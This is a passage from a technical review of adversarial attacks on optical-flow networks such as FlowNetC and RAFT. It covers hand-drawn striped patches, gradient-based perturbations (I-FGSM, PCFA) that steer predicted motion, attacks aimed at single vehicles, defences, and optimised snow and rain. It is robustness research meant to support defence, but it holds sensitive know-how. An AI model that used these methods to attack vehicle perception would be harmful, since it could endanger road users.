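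The stripes produce high scores over a large area, whereas the corner of a window would produce one clear peak. Later layers work out the motion at each place by combining its scores with those around it. According to Schrodi and colleagues, these layers spread the high, ambiguous scores into the surrounding area, where they outnumber the correct matches. That would explain why the damage reaches so far beyond the patch.

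This is the aperture problem again, with the receptive field as the aperture. Before the correlation layer, each FlowNetC feature depends on a square 31 pixels wide, compared with 106 pixels for RAFT and 631 for the first correlation layer in PWC-Net. On a striped disc 102 pixels wide, a 31-pixel square centred within about 29 pixels of the middle covers only stripes. A 106-pixel square always extends past the disc's edge, so every RAFT feature includes some of the surroundings, which can help distinguish one stripe from the next. RAFT also compares all pairs of places and pools the scores over larger areas, which further widens the region each match draws on.

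### A patch drawn by hand

If this explanation is right, an attacker doesn't need the network to make a patch. Schrodi and colleagues drew a disc of thin vertical black and white stripes and pasted it into the KITTI 2015 images. The table compares endpoint errors, in pixels, for this disc and for trained patches of the same width (153 pixels).

| Network | No patch | Trained patch, worst placement | Stripes, median placement | Stripes, worst placement |
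|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 11.50 | 51.99 | 30.97 | 52.27 |
| FlowNetS | 14.33 | 17.92 | 14.55 | 22.32 |
| FlowNet2 | 10.07 | 13.36 | 13.84 | 24.35 |
| SpyNet | 24.26 | 25.84 | 22.20 | 26.62 |
| PWC-Net | 12.55 | 17.70 | 11.42 | 16.26 |
| RAFT | 5.86 | 9.01 | 5.17 | 8.96 |

On FlowNetC, the stripes do as much harm as a trained patch, and even at a median placement they nearly triple the error. Their effect also depends on their size, as the receptive field would suggest. A disc 25 pixels wide, smaller than FlowNetC's receptive field, raised the median error only to 11.66 pixels. A 51-pixel disc raised it to 15.81 pixels, and a 102-pixel disc raised it to 23.41.

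Adding the patch lowers the median error for SpyNet, PWC-Net and RAFT. This is probably because the patch replaces pixels whose motion is hard to estimate with a stationary disc, whose motion these networks mostly estimate correctly.

The stripes hurt FlowNet2 and FlowNetS more than the trained patches did. Training should have found something at least as harmful, so it evidently stopped at a poor solution. A trained patch therefore gives only a lower bound on a network's vulnerability, and a low figure in the trained column is weak evidence of safety.

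Not every repeating pattern works. When Schrodi and colleagues varied the stripes on FlowNetC, thick stripes lost their effect, and diagonal ones did less harm than vertical or horizontal ones. Other colour pairs also worked, though some did less damage. The error rose with the contrast between the stripes, and rose faster at higher contrast. The plain checkerboard in *Detection Defenses*, 100 pixels wide, raised FlowNetC's error only from 15.42 to 16.21 pixels, even though a checkerboard repeats in two directions. The size of its squares may be the reason, since stripe thickness matters so much.

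### Widening the receptive field

The repair follows from the diagnosis: give each feature a wider view before the network compares the frames. The width of a receptive field is

$$r = 1 + \sum_i (k_i - 1)\, s_i,$$

where $k_i$ is the width of the window in layer $i$ and $s_i$ is the spacing, in image pixels, between neighbouring points on that layer's input grid. FlowNetC has three layers before the correlation, with windows 7, 5 and 5 wide. Each layer halves the resolution, so the spacings are 1, 2 and 4, and $r = 1 + 6 + 8 + 16 = 31$.

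Schrodi and colleagues kept the first layer, shrank the other windows to 3 and used four layers instead of one at each of the three resolutions. After the first layer, four layers have a spacing of 2, four have 4 and three have 8. This gives $r = 1 + 6 + 16 + 32 + 48 = 103$, almost the same as RAFT's. They also adopted most of RAFT's training recipe, including its optimiser and its random changes to the training images, reasoning that a network that estimates motion better should also cope better with a difficult pattern.

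The resulting network, Robust FlowNetC, has an error of 9.95 pixels without a patch, compared with 11.50 for the original. With the largest striped disc at the worst placement, the errors are 13.64 and 52.27 pixels. Patches trained specifically against Robust FlowNetC did no better. A network can seem robust because the attacker's gradient calculation fails, as it did with LGS. But the hand-drawn stripes need no gradients, and they failed too. Scheurer and colleagues confirmed the improvement in *Detection Defenses* with patches they trained themselves, which changed the flow outside the patch by an average of 73.74 pixels in FlowNetC and 1.78 in Robust FlowNetC.

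The repaired network also handles patches that move. Schrodi and colleagues shifted the patch by up to 50 pixels between frames, turned it by any angle and changed its size by up to 5%. The network still estimated the surrounding motion correctly, with slight errors on the patch itself when the patch rotated. When the patch moved as part of the static scene, the worst-case error for the largest patch rose from 12.11 to 14.57 pixels, mainly because patches near the edge of the first frame had left the second.

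The repair changed both the encoder and the training, so either could have caused the improvement. Two further experiments point to the encoder's receptive field. In one, Schrodi and colleagues built encoders with fields from 19 to 103 pixels wide, and the worst-case error generally fell as the field grew. But the two encoders with 5-pixel windows, whose fields were 31 and 87 pixels wide, did worse than the encoders closest to them in field width, so something besides field width also matters.

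In the other experiment, Schrodi and colleagues widened the field without adding layers, by spacing out the points that each window samples. At the widest spacing, a trained patch 102 pixels wide was no longer much more harmful than a patch of random noise, with worst-case errors of 23.4 and 23.32 pixels. But the network had also become much less accurate, with an error of 18.81 pixels on clean frames, so they recommend adding layers instead.

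The noise result also helps interpret the other worst-case figures, because any opaque disc hides part of the scene, and at a bad placement that alone can add several pixels of error. This probably accounts for some of the remaining gap between Robust FlowNetC's 9.95 and 13.64 pixels.

The repair only protects against patches. Global perturbations made for a particular frame pair can still steer Robust FlowNetC toward a chosen flow, and snow can badly degrade its estimates.

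### Making RAFT vulnerable

If a narrow receptive field causes the weakness, narrowing a robust network's receptive field should introduce the same weakness. Schrodi and colleagues gave RAFT the original FlowNetC encoder and retrained it. In some versions they also removed RAFT's context encoder, a separate subnetwork that reads only the first frame and feeds the update unit directly. The table gives the errors with the 153-pixel-wide striped disc.

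| Encoder before the correlation | Context encoder | No patch | Median placement | Worst placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT's own | kept | 5.86 | 5.17 | 8.96 |
| RAFT's own | removed | 6.88 | 6.10 | 11.31 |
| FlowNetC's | kept | 5.84 | 5.92 | 11.60 |
| FlowNetC's | removed | 6.33 | 9.37 | 20.99 |

According to the paper's poster, RAFT becomes vulnerable when its receptive field before the correlation layer shrinks, but the error grows much more when the context encoder is also removed. Shrinking the field alone raises the worst-case error by 2.6 pixels, removing the context encoder alone raises it by 2.4, and doing both raises it by 12. The context encoder seems to act as a second safeguard, probably because it gives the update unit information about the scene that doesn't pass through the correlations. Even the weakest version of RAFT does far better than FlowNetC, so the parts after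 the correlation layer also limit the damage.

The third row is the most useful for anyone choosing a network. RAFT with FlowNetC's encoder and the context encoder is as accurate on clean frames as the standard version, with an error of 5.84 pixels against 5.86, but it is clearly more vulnerable, which an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal.

### Why FlowNet2 looked worse in 2019

Ranjan and colleagues found that the largest patch raised FlowNet2's error from 11.90 to 59.58 pixels. Schrodi and colleagues measured an error of only 13.36 pixels with a patch of the same size, even though they used the worst placement in each image, which should give a higher error than the random placements in the earlier study.

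The supplement explains much of the gap. Before a network receives an image, a program rescales its pixel values, and it must do so exactly as it did in training. Ilg and colleagues had trained FlowNet2 on values from 0 to 1, minus the average of each colour channel. Ranjan and colleagues had rescaled the images to run from −1 to 1. When Schrodi and colleagues repeated the attack with both scalings, they got these errors for the largest patch at the worst placement:

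| Network | 2019 scaling, no patch | 2019 scaling, patch | Training scaling, no patch | Training scaling, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 14.52 | 197.00 | 11.50 | 51.99 |
| FlowNet2 | 11.82 | 43.14 | 10.07 | 13.36 |

The 2019 scaling doubles the difference between black and white, which may be why it made the attack so much stronger. Correlation scores are products of features from the two frames, so doubling the features in both would make the scores about four times as large. The effect of contrast on the striped patch is consistent with this explanation.

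Independent measurements support the corrected baseline. Reijalt and colleagues ran both networks unattacked on KITTI and measured errors of 11.50 pixels for FlowNetC and 10.09 for FlowNet2. *Detection Defenses* reports a clean error of 15.42 pixels for FlowNetC, which is closer to the 2019 value, so the 73.74-pixel change measured in that paper may also be inflated.

Scaling does not explain the whole difference from the 2019 results. Even with the 2019 scaling, FlowNet2's worst-case error was 43.14 pixels, below the 59.58 that Ranjan and colleagues found at random placements. The newer patch was probably weaker, which would fit with the stripes causing an error 11 pixels higher under the correct scaling. The striped result is therefore the best estimate of FlowNet2's weakness. The network's error more than doubles at the worst placement, from 10.07 to 24.35 pixels, and rises by about a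 third at a median one. FlowNetC remains badly vulnerable under either scaling, so the main finding of 2019 stands for that network.

### Could an attacker use the worst placement?

The stripes harm every network in these tests at one placement or another. Schrodi and colleagues consider this hard to exploit in a physical attack and compare the harm to the local errors that flow networks make on difficult frames anyway. Their view is reasonable for networks such as RAFT, because the worst placement differs from image to image, and the researchers found it by trying hundreds of positions and comparing each result with the true flow. Someone who sticks a poster to a wall can't do either, and the poster's position in the image changes as the car moves.

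A poster also has a limited useful range, because only thin, high-contrast stripes work well. Stripes that are 4 pixels wide at 20 metres are 16 pixels wide at 5 metres and 2 pixels wide at 40 metres, and a little further away the camera blurs them into grey. A car at 72 kilometres an hour covers the stretch from 40 to 10 metres in a second and a half. *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* similarly objects that earlier physical attacks fail when the target changes its angle or position. Black and white stripes avoid the problem of colours that a printer can't reproduce, but Schrodi and colleagues pasted theirs in digitally, so how well a print would work is an open question.

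The argument has two weaknesses. First, an attacker can choose the patch's position deliberately. Schrodi and colleagues found that patches near large motion, such as a fast-moving object, can severely degrade even PWC-Net and RAFT, and stripes on the side of a vehicle would stay close to such motion. Second, a small average error can include a large error in one area. RAFT's worst-case error, averaged over the whole image, is 3.1 pixels above its clean error. If all of that increase fell on 5% of the pixels, roughly the area of a nearby car, the added error there would be 62 pixels.

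The objection fails entirely for FlowNetC, because even the median placement is harmful. *Detection Defenses* describes patches as working largely regardless of location, which fits FlowNetC but not the networks that resist the stripes at most positions.

Fences, blinds and pedestrian crossings produce similar patterns without an attacker. Schrodi and colleagues argue that a patch of this kind simply makes the local matching problem harder. If so, ordinary progress on repeating textures should also make networks more resistant to patches. However, that progress may come with worse performance on other scenes. Reijalt and colleagues tested networks on 250 real frame pairs with repeating textures, and among the strongest networks, those that ranked high on these pairs tended to rank lower on scenes with changing light or hidden objects.

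## Perturbations that steer the whole motion field toward a chosen target

An attacker who can change every pixel of both frames can fool even a network whose wide receptive field protects it from a striped disc. Schrodi and colleagues demonstrated this on PWC-Net, RAFT and their own repaired network, Robust FlowNetC. With barely visible changes, they made networks output motion unrelated to the video. Their target flows included the true flow of a different KITTI scene and a motion field in the shape of the number 42.

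### Ten small steps toward any target

Their method, the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), comes from work on image classifiers. The attacker runs the network, measures the distance $\mathcal{L}$ between its output and the target flow, and calculates how that distance depends on each colour value in the two frames. Each value then moves by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction reduces the distance:

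$$\delta^{(n+1)} = \delta^{(n)} - \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, \mathcal{L}(f_{\text{attacked}}, f_{\text{target}})\big).$$

Schrodi and colleagues used a step size $\alpha$ of 0.002 and limited the change in any value to 0.02, or about 5 grey levels out of 255. Ten steps are enough to reach that limit, but they took 100 when the target was the number 42.

The number of values an attacker can change helps explain why such small changes suffice. A typical KITTI frame has 1,242 × 375 pixels, so two frames with three colour channels give the attacker about 2.8 million values to adjust, while the flow field contains 0.93 million numbers. There are six adjustable values for every flow vector, and their small effects add up. This doesn't prove that every target is reachable, but on ten randomly chosen KITTI pairs, the attacked flow ended up closer to the target than to the true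 flow, and a larger perturbation limit brought it closer still.

The sign step is crude because it changes every value by the same amount, however little that value affects the flow. Schmalfuss and colleagues also object that I-FGSM usually stays within its perturbation limit by stopping after so few steps that no value could have exceeded it. The attack therefore never searches among the perturbations near the limit.

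### The Perturbation-Constrained Flow Attack

Their alternative, the Perturbation-Constrained Flow Attack (PCFA), treats the size limit as part of the optimisation. For frames $F_1$ and $F_2$ with $I$ pixels and $C$ colour channels each, it solves

$$\min_{\delta_1,\delta_2}\; \mathcal{L}(f_{\text{attacked}}, f_{\text{target}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert(\delta_1,\delta_2)\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon\sqrt{2IC}, \qquad 0 \le F_k + \delta_k \le 1.$$

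The norm is the square root of the sum of all $2IC$ squared changes, so it grows with the image even if each pixel changes by the same amount. The factor $\sqrt{2IC}$ cancels this growth and makes $\varepsilon$ a limit on the root-mean-square change per colour value, comparable between images of any size. Because this limits an average, the attacker can change some pixels more than others. With $\varepsilon = 0.005$, an attacker who altered only 1% of the pixels could change each of their colour values by 0.05.

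To enforce the limit, PCFA adds a penalty to the quantity it minimises:

$$\phi = \mathcal{L}(f_{\text{attacked}}, f_{\text{target}}) + \mu\, \max\!\big(0,\; \lVert(\delta_1,\delta_2)\rVert_2^2 - 2IC\,\varepsilon^2\big).$$

Inside the limit, the penalty is zero and the objective depends only on the flow. Outside it, a large $\mu$ (500,000 in most experiments) makes the penalty for any excess outweigh the possible gain. The lengths are squared because the derivative of an unsquared length is undefined at zero, where the frames are unaltered. The penalty has a kink at the limit, which can cause problems for optimisers that expect smooth functions. A smooth penalty would have required solving a series of optimisation problems, so Schmalfuss and colleagues kept the kink and found that it worked well in practice.

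The altered frames must also contain valid colours. Earlier attacks clipped any value that fell below 0 or rose above 1. PCFA can instead use a change of variables, which replaces $\delta_k$ with an unrestricted variable $w_k$:

$$F_k + \delta_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_k) + 1\big).$$

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the right side lies between 0 and 1 for any $w_k$. A mid-grey value of 0.5 corresponds to $w = 0$, and a nearly white value of 0.99 corresponds to $w = 2.3$. The same small change in $w$ changes the brightness only about one twenty-fifth as much at $w = 2.3$ as at $w = 0$. Unlike clipping, which stops values abruptly at black or white, this makes them gradually harder to change as they approach either limit.

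PCFA uses the L-BFGS optimiser, which estimates how the slope changes from the last few gradients and uses that estimate to choose its next step. Storing this information in full for 2.8 million variables would take a matrix with almost 8 trillion entries, so L-BFGS keeps only a short history. PCFA takes 20 steps per frame pair.

### Three ways to measure the distance to the target

Schmalfuss and colleagues tried three versions of $\mathcal{L}$. The first, the average endpoint error, has an undefined derivative wherever the attacked vector equals the target vector, but this rarely caused problems under a tight size limit. The second, the mean squared error, avoids the problem by squaring each distance, but this gives a few very wrong vectors a large influence. The third, the cosine similarity from the patch attack, compares only the vectors' directions.

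The cosine is undefined for a target of zero motion because its formula divides by the target's length, which is zero. In the experiments with this target, the perturbation kept its initial value. The table gives the average distance in pixels between RAFT's attacked flow and zero flow on the KITTI test set, with $\varepsilon = 0.005$.

| Loss | With clipping | With change of variables |
|---|---|---|
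| Average endpoint error | 3.76 | 3.54 |
| Mean squared error | 10.51 | 7.46 |
| Cosine similarity | 32.37 | 32.37 |

The cosine loss also does badly when the target is the reversed flow, the case it was designed for. The distance between a flow and its reverse is twice the flow's length, so this attack starts about 65 pixels from its target. Using the endpoint error as the loss, with the change of variables, cut this distance to 18.84 pixels. The cosine loss increased it to 86.00 pixels with the change of variables and 129.44 with clipping, because it does not limit the length of the reversed vectors.

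### A worked example: erasing the motion from a street scene

The cosine attack failed and left the frames unchanged, so 32.37 pixels is the average length of the vectors that RAFT outputs on these scenes without an attack. The best version of PCFA reduced this average by 89%, to 3.54 pixels, under the limit $\varepsilon = 0.005$, which corresponds to $0.005 \times 255 \approx 1.3$ grey levels.

In a static scene, the flow is roughly proportional to the speed of the camera. If the remaining vectors kept their original pattern and were only shorter, a program that estimated a car's speed from the flow would mistake 72 kilometres an hour for about 8.

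Larger perturbations bring the predicted motion closer to the target. In the examples Schmalfuss and colleagues show, an average change of 5% of the colour range erased the visible motion. At 10%, the predictions of all five networks they tested came close to any of the targets, including a motion field from an unrelated Sintel scene. PCFA got closer to zero flow than I-FGSM on every network and at every perturbation size. The comparison somewhat favours PCFA, because I-FGSM had only 10 steps and a single L-BFGS step can require several runs of the network.

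### Why strength and robustness need separate measurements

The robustness score measures how far the output moved, which matters to a developer choosing a network. An attacker wants to know how close the output came to the target. Schmalfuss and colleagues measure this with attack strength, the endpoint error between the attacked flow and the target flow, so a lower value means a stronger attack.

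Once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.01, I-FGSM moves the flow about as far from its original state as PCFA does, but leaves it further from the target. A developer who looked only at the robustness score would therefore consider the two attacks about equally good.

Schmalfuss and colleagues give two reasons why neither measure uses the true flow. First, accuracy and robustness probably conflict, so a single figure shouldn't combine the two. Second, altering the frames changes their true flow, and for a global perturbation nobody knows the new one. Lao and colleagues dispute the second reason, arguing that an imperceptible perturbation can't change the physical motion, so the original true flow still applies.

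Both positions are defensible because optical flow is apparent motion. Uniformly raising a brightness ramp looks the same as sliding it, so an altered image can in principle contain different apparent motion. However, a car has to respond to how things physically move, and changing an image by 1.3 grey levels does not alter that. The error against the original true flow is therefore the better measure of danger. The robustness score has the practical advantage of working on any video, with or without true flow.

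### One pattern for both frames, or two

PCFA can produce both disjoint and joint perturbations, either for one frame pair or for many. The table gives the average distance to zero flow, in pixels, after each kind of attack on the KITTI test set, again with $\varepsilon = 0.005$. All these attacks use clipping, because the change of variables makes each perturbation depend on the colours of its own frame and so can't produce a joint one.

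| Network | Frame-specific, disjoint | Frame-specific, joint | Universal, disjoint | Universal, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 3.22 | 4.16 | 22.03 | 20.49 |
| SpyNet | 4.54 | 5.84 | 14.57 | 14.19 |
| PWC-Net | 4.28 | 3.82 | 19.13 | 18.99 |
| RAFT | 3.76 | 5.35 | 28.88 | 28.53 |
| GMA | 3.59 | 4.78 | 28.49 | 27.17 |

Joint perturbations, which add the same pattern to both frames, work surprisingly well. Brightening both frames equally does not affect the brightness constancy equation, yet a joint pattern removes most of the motion from every network's predicted flow. The pattern may act as a faint texture that stays still while the scene moves behind it. However, a stationary texture would not imitate reversed flow, and universal joint perturbations also beat disjoint ones for that target.

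The advantage of joint perturbations can't be a property of the networks, because an attacker who can choose two patterns can choose the same one twice. The best disjoint perturbation is therefore at least as strong as the best joint one. Where the joint figure is lower, as for PWC-Net and in both universal columns, the optimiser missed a better disjoint solution. Schmalfuss and colleagues suspect that training in small batches overfits the perturbation to each batch, and that using the same perturbation on both frames counteracts this.

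### Universal perturbations disturb the flow but do not control it

The last two columns show how much weaker an attack is when the attacker can't see the frames in advance. A universal perturbation reduces the average motion RAFT estimates from 32.37 pixels to 28.53, while a frame-specific perturbation of the same size reduces it to less than 4.

Schrodi and colleagues tested their own universal perturbations and concluded that flow networks are robust to them. They ran I-FGSM for five steps per update and saw no severe loss of accuracy at a limit of 0.02, though they did at much larger limits. Schmalfuss and colleagues, however, present universal perturbations as a working black-box attack. They trained a joint pattern for each network on the KITTI training set, then applied each pattern to every network on the test set. The table gives the robustness scores in pixels, with a row for each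 pattern and a column for each attacked network.

| Pattern made on | FlowNet2 attacked | SpyNet attacked | PWC-Net attacked | RAFT attacked | GMA attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 3.29 | 0.60 | 1.53 | 2.88 | 3.12 |
| SpyNet | 2.69 | 2.25 | 2.19 | 1.87 | 2.14 |
| PWC-Net | 2.22 | 0.57 | 2.99 | 2.52 | 2.97 |
| RAFT | 1.17 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 3.52 | 3.95 |
| GMA | 1.12 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 3.19 | 3.81 |

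The two results are compatible. A perturbation used on the network it was made for moves the flow by 2 to 4 pixels, which is small compared with the average motion of 32 pixels and gives the attacker little control over the resulting flow. Schrodi and colleagues measured error against the true flow. By that measure, the networks withstand universal attacks on KITTI, because a 3-pixel shift may barely raise the average error of a network that is already off by 6 or 12 pixels.

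Schrodi and colleagues' broader conclusion, that networks are safe as long as attackers have no access to the image stream, is too strong. On Sintel, universal perturbations moved RAFT's flow by 6.79 to 8.44 pixels, whichever network they came from. RAFT's normal error on Sintel's final pass is about 2.7 pixels, so a shift of 8.44 would at least double it on scenes of similar difficulty. Schrodi and colleagues also found exceptions on KITTI, mainly in dark, uniform areas such as shadows, and when the camera moved fast.

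Transfer depends on how similar the networks are. GMA builds on RAFT, and a pattern made on RAFT disturbs GMA even more than GMA's own pattern does. Patterns made on either network hardly affect the older designs. Transfer is easier in the other direction. A pattern made on FlowNet2 changes RAFT's flow by 2.88 pixels, about four-fifths as much as RAFT's own pattern does. An attacker who doesn't know RAFT's weights can therefore make the pattern on FlowNet2, a network from 2016, with little loss of effect. Schmalfuss and colleagues observed that the patterns for RAFT and GMA are fine-scale, and suggest that networks whose patterns transfer well rely on more general features.

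They also compared their universal patterns with the printed-patch attack, using patches 102 pixels wide. The patches changed the flow by only 0.76 to 1.38 pixels, against 2.25 to 3.81 for PCFA. To check that the comparison was fair, they estimated how much a patch changes the image, in the same units as the PCFA perturbation. A patch of that width covers 1.75% of a KITTI frame. If it alters the colours beneath it by 3% to 30% on average, the root-mean-square change over the whole frame is $\sqrt{0.0175}$ times that, or 0.40% to 3.97%. PCFA used 0.50%, near the bottom of this range. However, the patch's task was harder because it had to work at any position and angle.

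### Are accurate networks less robust?

Schmalfuss and colleagues compared each network's benchmark error with its robustness score under a frame-specific zero-flow attack. On both KITTI and Sintel, SpyNet was the least accurate but most robust network, RAFT and GMA were the most accurate but least robust, and FlowNet2 and PWC-Net fell in between. The team interpreted this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, which researchers had already proposed for image classifiers.

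On KITTI, the choice of target exaggerates the effect. An attack that erases all motion moves the output by exactly the length of the original vectors, so a network that outputs longer vectors gets a worse score for the same total failure. Those lengths can be roughly estimated from the results for universal attacks toward reversed flow. The output starts at twice the average vector length from that target, and the attacks barely reduce the distance, so half of the remaining distance approximates the average length. This gives about 15 pixels for SpyNet, 20 for PWC-Net, 22 for FlowNet2 and 30 for GMA, compared with the known 32 for RAFT. Ranking the networks by length gives nearly the same order as ranking them by robustness score.

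A fairer comparison is the share of motion that remains after the disjoint frame-specific attack. By these estimates, it is about 30% for SpyNet, 21% for PWC-Net, 15% for FlowNet2 and 12% for RAFT and GMA. The trade-off still runs in the same direction, but FlowNet2's motion is almost as easy to erase as RAFT's. The universal attacks on Sintel are stronger evidence of the trade-off, because they stop well short of erasing the motion. They moved SpyNet's flow by at most 2.05 pixels and RAFT's by at least 6.79.

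However, the trade-off is specific to this kind of attack. RAFT is among the most robust networks against patches, and the robustness ranking reverses under simulated snow.

### Attacks on a single vehicle

PCFA pushes every vector toward the target, but an attacker may care about one car. Koren, Talker and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow*, point out that a straightforward attack is easy to spot in the output, where the smooth flow of the background breaks up into clutter. Their attack tries to change the flow on the chosen objects while leaving the rest alone. It maximises

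$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{target}} \lvert V' - V\rvert_1 \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{HW - N}\sum_{\text{elsewhere}} \lvert V' - V\rvert_1,$$

where $V$ and $V'$ are the original and attacked flow, $N$ is the number of target pixels and $HW$ the number of all pixels. The second part is the consistency term, and here $\alpha$ sets its weight. A second mask determines which pixels the attacker may alter. The attack chooses where the flow goes wrong but not what it becomes, since it only drives the vectors on the target away from their original values.

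Koren and colleagues attacked five networks trained on KITTI, including RAFT and LiteFlowNet, using KITTI's labels to locate the vehicles. They took two sign-gradient steps on the first frame only, changing it by about one grey level on average. When they could alter the whole frame, the consistency term increased the damage to the vehicles by 60% and reduced unwanted changes elsewhere by 60%. When they could alter only the vehicles' pixels, the term left the damage about the same and reduced the unwanted changes by 35%.

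The extra damage to the vehicles is odd, because adding a second objective can't improve the best attainable result on the first. With only two steps, the plain attack must have been far from its best, so the 60% gain reflects the weak baseline as much as the consistency term. The reduction in side effects is better supported. The term also made whole-frame attacks computed on RAFT 44% stronger on average against the other networks.

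The researchers then passed the corrupted flow to a program that estimates the time to collision. Such programs can use the rate at which an object grows in the image. An object that grows by 5% per frame, for instance, is about 20 frames from impact, or one second at 20 frames per second. In one example, the attack made a vehicle with a long time to collision seem close to impact, which could trigger needless braking.

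Koren and colleagues measured how detectable the attack was by the mismatch left after warping one frame onto the other, and by the change in the flow after slightly blurring the input. For the same detection score, the consistent attack disturbed the time to collision up to three times as much as the plain one. The advantage was much smaller when only the vehicle's pixels could change. The results are average scores and don't measure how often a working detector would raise an alarm.

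*CosPGD* (2023) improves the search for a perturbation by modifying projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps along the sign of the gradient and returns the perturbation to the allowed range whenever it leaves it. At each pixel, *CosPGD* computes how well the prediction aligns with the target and scales that pixel's loss by the score. In zero-flow attacks on RAFT, the two methods performed similarly over a few steps, but from the tenth step onward *CosPGD* came significantly closer to the target on both KITTI and Sintel.

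### Newer networks

*FlowBench* (Agnihotri, Caspary and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison so far, tested 57 trained versions of flow networks on three datasets with nine adversarial attacks and 23 kinds of image corruption. It consistently found that the networks with the best benchmark accuracy were unreliable. This supports the direction of the 2022 result on a far broader sample, and because the comparison used nine attacks, the finding is less likely to be an artefact of one target or optimiser.

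In *On the Generalization of Optical Flow*, Bauer, Bruhn and Schmalfuss (2025) found no notable correlation between a network's resistance to attacks and its ability to handle unfamiliar footage. They measured the latter as effective robustness, meaning how much better a network performs on new datasets than its accuracy on familiar data would predict. The supplement reports zero-flow PCFA attacks on 20 network variants, including FlowFormer, MemFlow and all three sizes of SEA-RAFT. Developers who choose a network because it generalises well therefore still have to test its resistance to attacks.

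Researchers have attacked SEA-RAFT in the same way as its predecessors, but WAFT is not among the 20 variants in these tests. WAFT produced the least false motion under natural changes of light in the tests by Reijalt and colleagues, but nobody optimised those changes against it. It also replaces the table of match scores with warping, so results for RAFT and its relatives are a poor guide to how well it would resist attack.

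### Training and averaging as defences

Adversarial training adds attacked frames to the training data. Schrodi and colleagues fine-tuned three networks for 30,000 steps on 194 KITTI image pairs, using each pair both with and without an I-FGSM perturbation recomputed during training. All three networks became more robust, including against a stronger variant of I-FGSM that was not used in training.

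Robustness cost accuracy, and stronger protection cost more. The table gives RAFT's endpoint error on unattacked frames after training with perturbations of different sizes.

| Largest change per colour value in training | RAFT's error without an attack (pixels) |
|---|---|
| no adversarial training | 5.47 |
| 0.002 | 5.96 |
| 0.005 | 7.13 |
| 0.01 | 8.96 |
| 0.02 | 10.15 |

Schrodi and colleagues call the effect of adversarial training on accuracy minor for RAFT and PWC-Net. That description fits training on the smallest perturbations, which raised RAFT's error by 9%, but training on the largest raised it by 86%. Robust FlowNetC lost considerable accuracy. Training on small perturbations preserved more of RAFT's accuracy but gave no significant protection against large ones. The tests used untargeted attacks of the same sign-gradient type as those in training, so the results don't establish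 how well the trained networks would withstand PCFA.

Lao and colleagues' stochastic-resonance defence averages features over slightly shifted copies of the input. They applied it to RAFT's feature extractor and tested it on everyday videos from the DAVIS dataset, using untargeted attacks that changed pixel values in the first frame by up to 10/256 (about 0.04). Averaging the features worked better than averaging the flow fields, but even the best result removed only 29.2% of the error the attack added.

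An attacker who knows about the averaging can calculate gradients through all the shifted copies. Lao and colleagues tested this for image classification, where the defence became less effective but still helped, and did not report such a test for flow. They argue that the attack is impractical because its memory use rises from 346 megabytes to 10.6 gigabytes for one small image, but many ordinary graphics cards have more memory than this. Flow networks process larger images, so the attack would need more memory, but an attacker preparing a universal perturbation would have to run the computation only once.

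### What the attacker needs

A frame-specific attack of this kind requires the network's weights. Many research networks are public, and if a company builds on one without changing it much, the attacker can use the public version as a good substitute. The attacker also has to read and replace the frames before they reach the network, which means breaking into the camera, the vehicle's computer or the connection between the two.

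This attack is harder to run on live video than in the experiments. Each L-BFGS step requires at least one forward and one backward pass through the network, so PCFA's 20 steps take more than 20 times as much computing as the flow estimate. At 20 frames per second, the attacker has 50 milliseconds to complete them. Schmalfuss and colleagues also attacked isolated pairs of frames, where they could change both. In a continuous video, each frame is the second of one pair and the first of the next. When a new frame arrives, the previous one has already gone to the network, so the attacker can change only the new one.

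The perturbation must then survive rounding and compression. PCFA works with continuous values, but most video is stored as whole grey levels, so a change of 1.3 levels leaves little margin for rounding. Compression would probably remove some of the fine pattern, though an attacker who alters the data after decompression avoids this.

A universal perturbation can be computed in advance, so an attacker who gained access to a camera's software once could add the same pattern to every frame without ever seeing the video. The attacker could also compute the pattern on a related network. However, a universal perturbation gives less control over the flow on driving scenes. Perturbations of the sizes tested could shift the flow by a few pixels but could not make a moving street appear to stand still.

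## Snow, rain and fog arranged to mislead motion estimates

Snow, rain and fog occur in real street scenes, unlike the faint patterns of a pixel-level attack, and they change an image far more. In *Distracting Downpour*, Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn (2023) measured how much ordinary-looking weather can harm motion estimates when an optimiser chooses where each flake or drop goes. They had first tried the idea with snow alone, in *Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow* (2022). Earlier weather attacks targeted programs that process single images, so their flakes didn't have to move plausibly between frames.

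### Rendering snow that an optimiser can adjust

The method needs a depth map, which gives the distance to the visible surface at each pixel, and the camera's position and orientation in both frames. Sintel provides all of these. The program scatters a fixed number of particles (3,000 for snow) at random through the visible part of the scene. It draws each one as a small greyscale picture of a flake, rotated at random, scaled down with distance and blurred as an out-of-focus lens would blur it.

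A flake starts at a three-dimensional position $p$ and moves by $m$ between the frames. The attacker can add an offset $\delta_1$ before this motion and another, $\delta_2$, after it. The flake then appears in the two images at

$$p_1^{I} = P(p + \delta_1), \qquad p_2^{I} = P\big(T(p + \delta_1) + m + \delta_2\big),$$

where $P$ projects a point onto the image and $T$ accounts for the camera's own movement. Nearby flakes therefore travel further across the image than distant ones, as they do in real snow. The offset $\delta_1$ changes the flake's place in both frames, while $\delta_2$ affects only the second. To draw a streak of rain, the program replaces each particle with 20 copies along its path and gives each copy a twentieth of the opacity.

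Attacks of this kind depend on gradients, and an ordinary renderer would block them in two places. If it rounded each flake to the nearest pixel, a tiny change in position would usually have no effect, so the program spreads the flake's picture over neighbouring pixels by interpolation. An ordinary renderer would also hide a flake completely once it passed behind an object. Here its visibility fades smoothly:

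$$V = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta(d - D)}},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the flake and $D$ the distance to the surface at the same pixel. Take a flake 0.1 units of depth behind a wall. With $\beta = 250$, the value for drawing the image, $V$ is about $10^{-11}$ and the flake is invisible. With $\beta = 30$, the value for calculating gradients, $V$ is about 0.05, so the optimiser can tell that moving the flake forward would reveal more of it.

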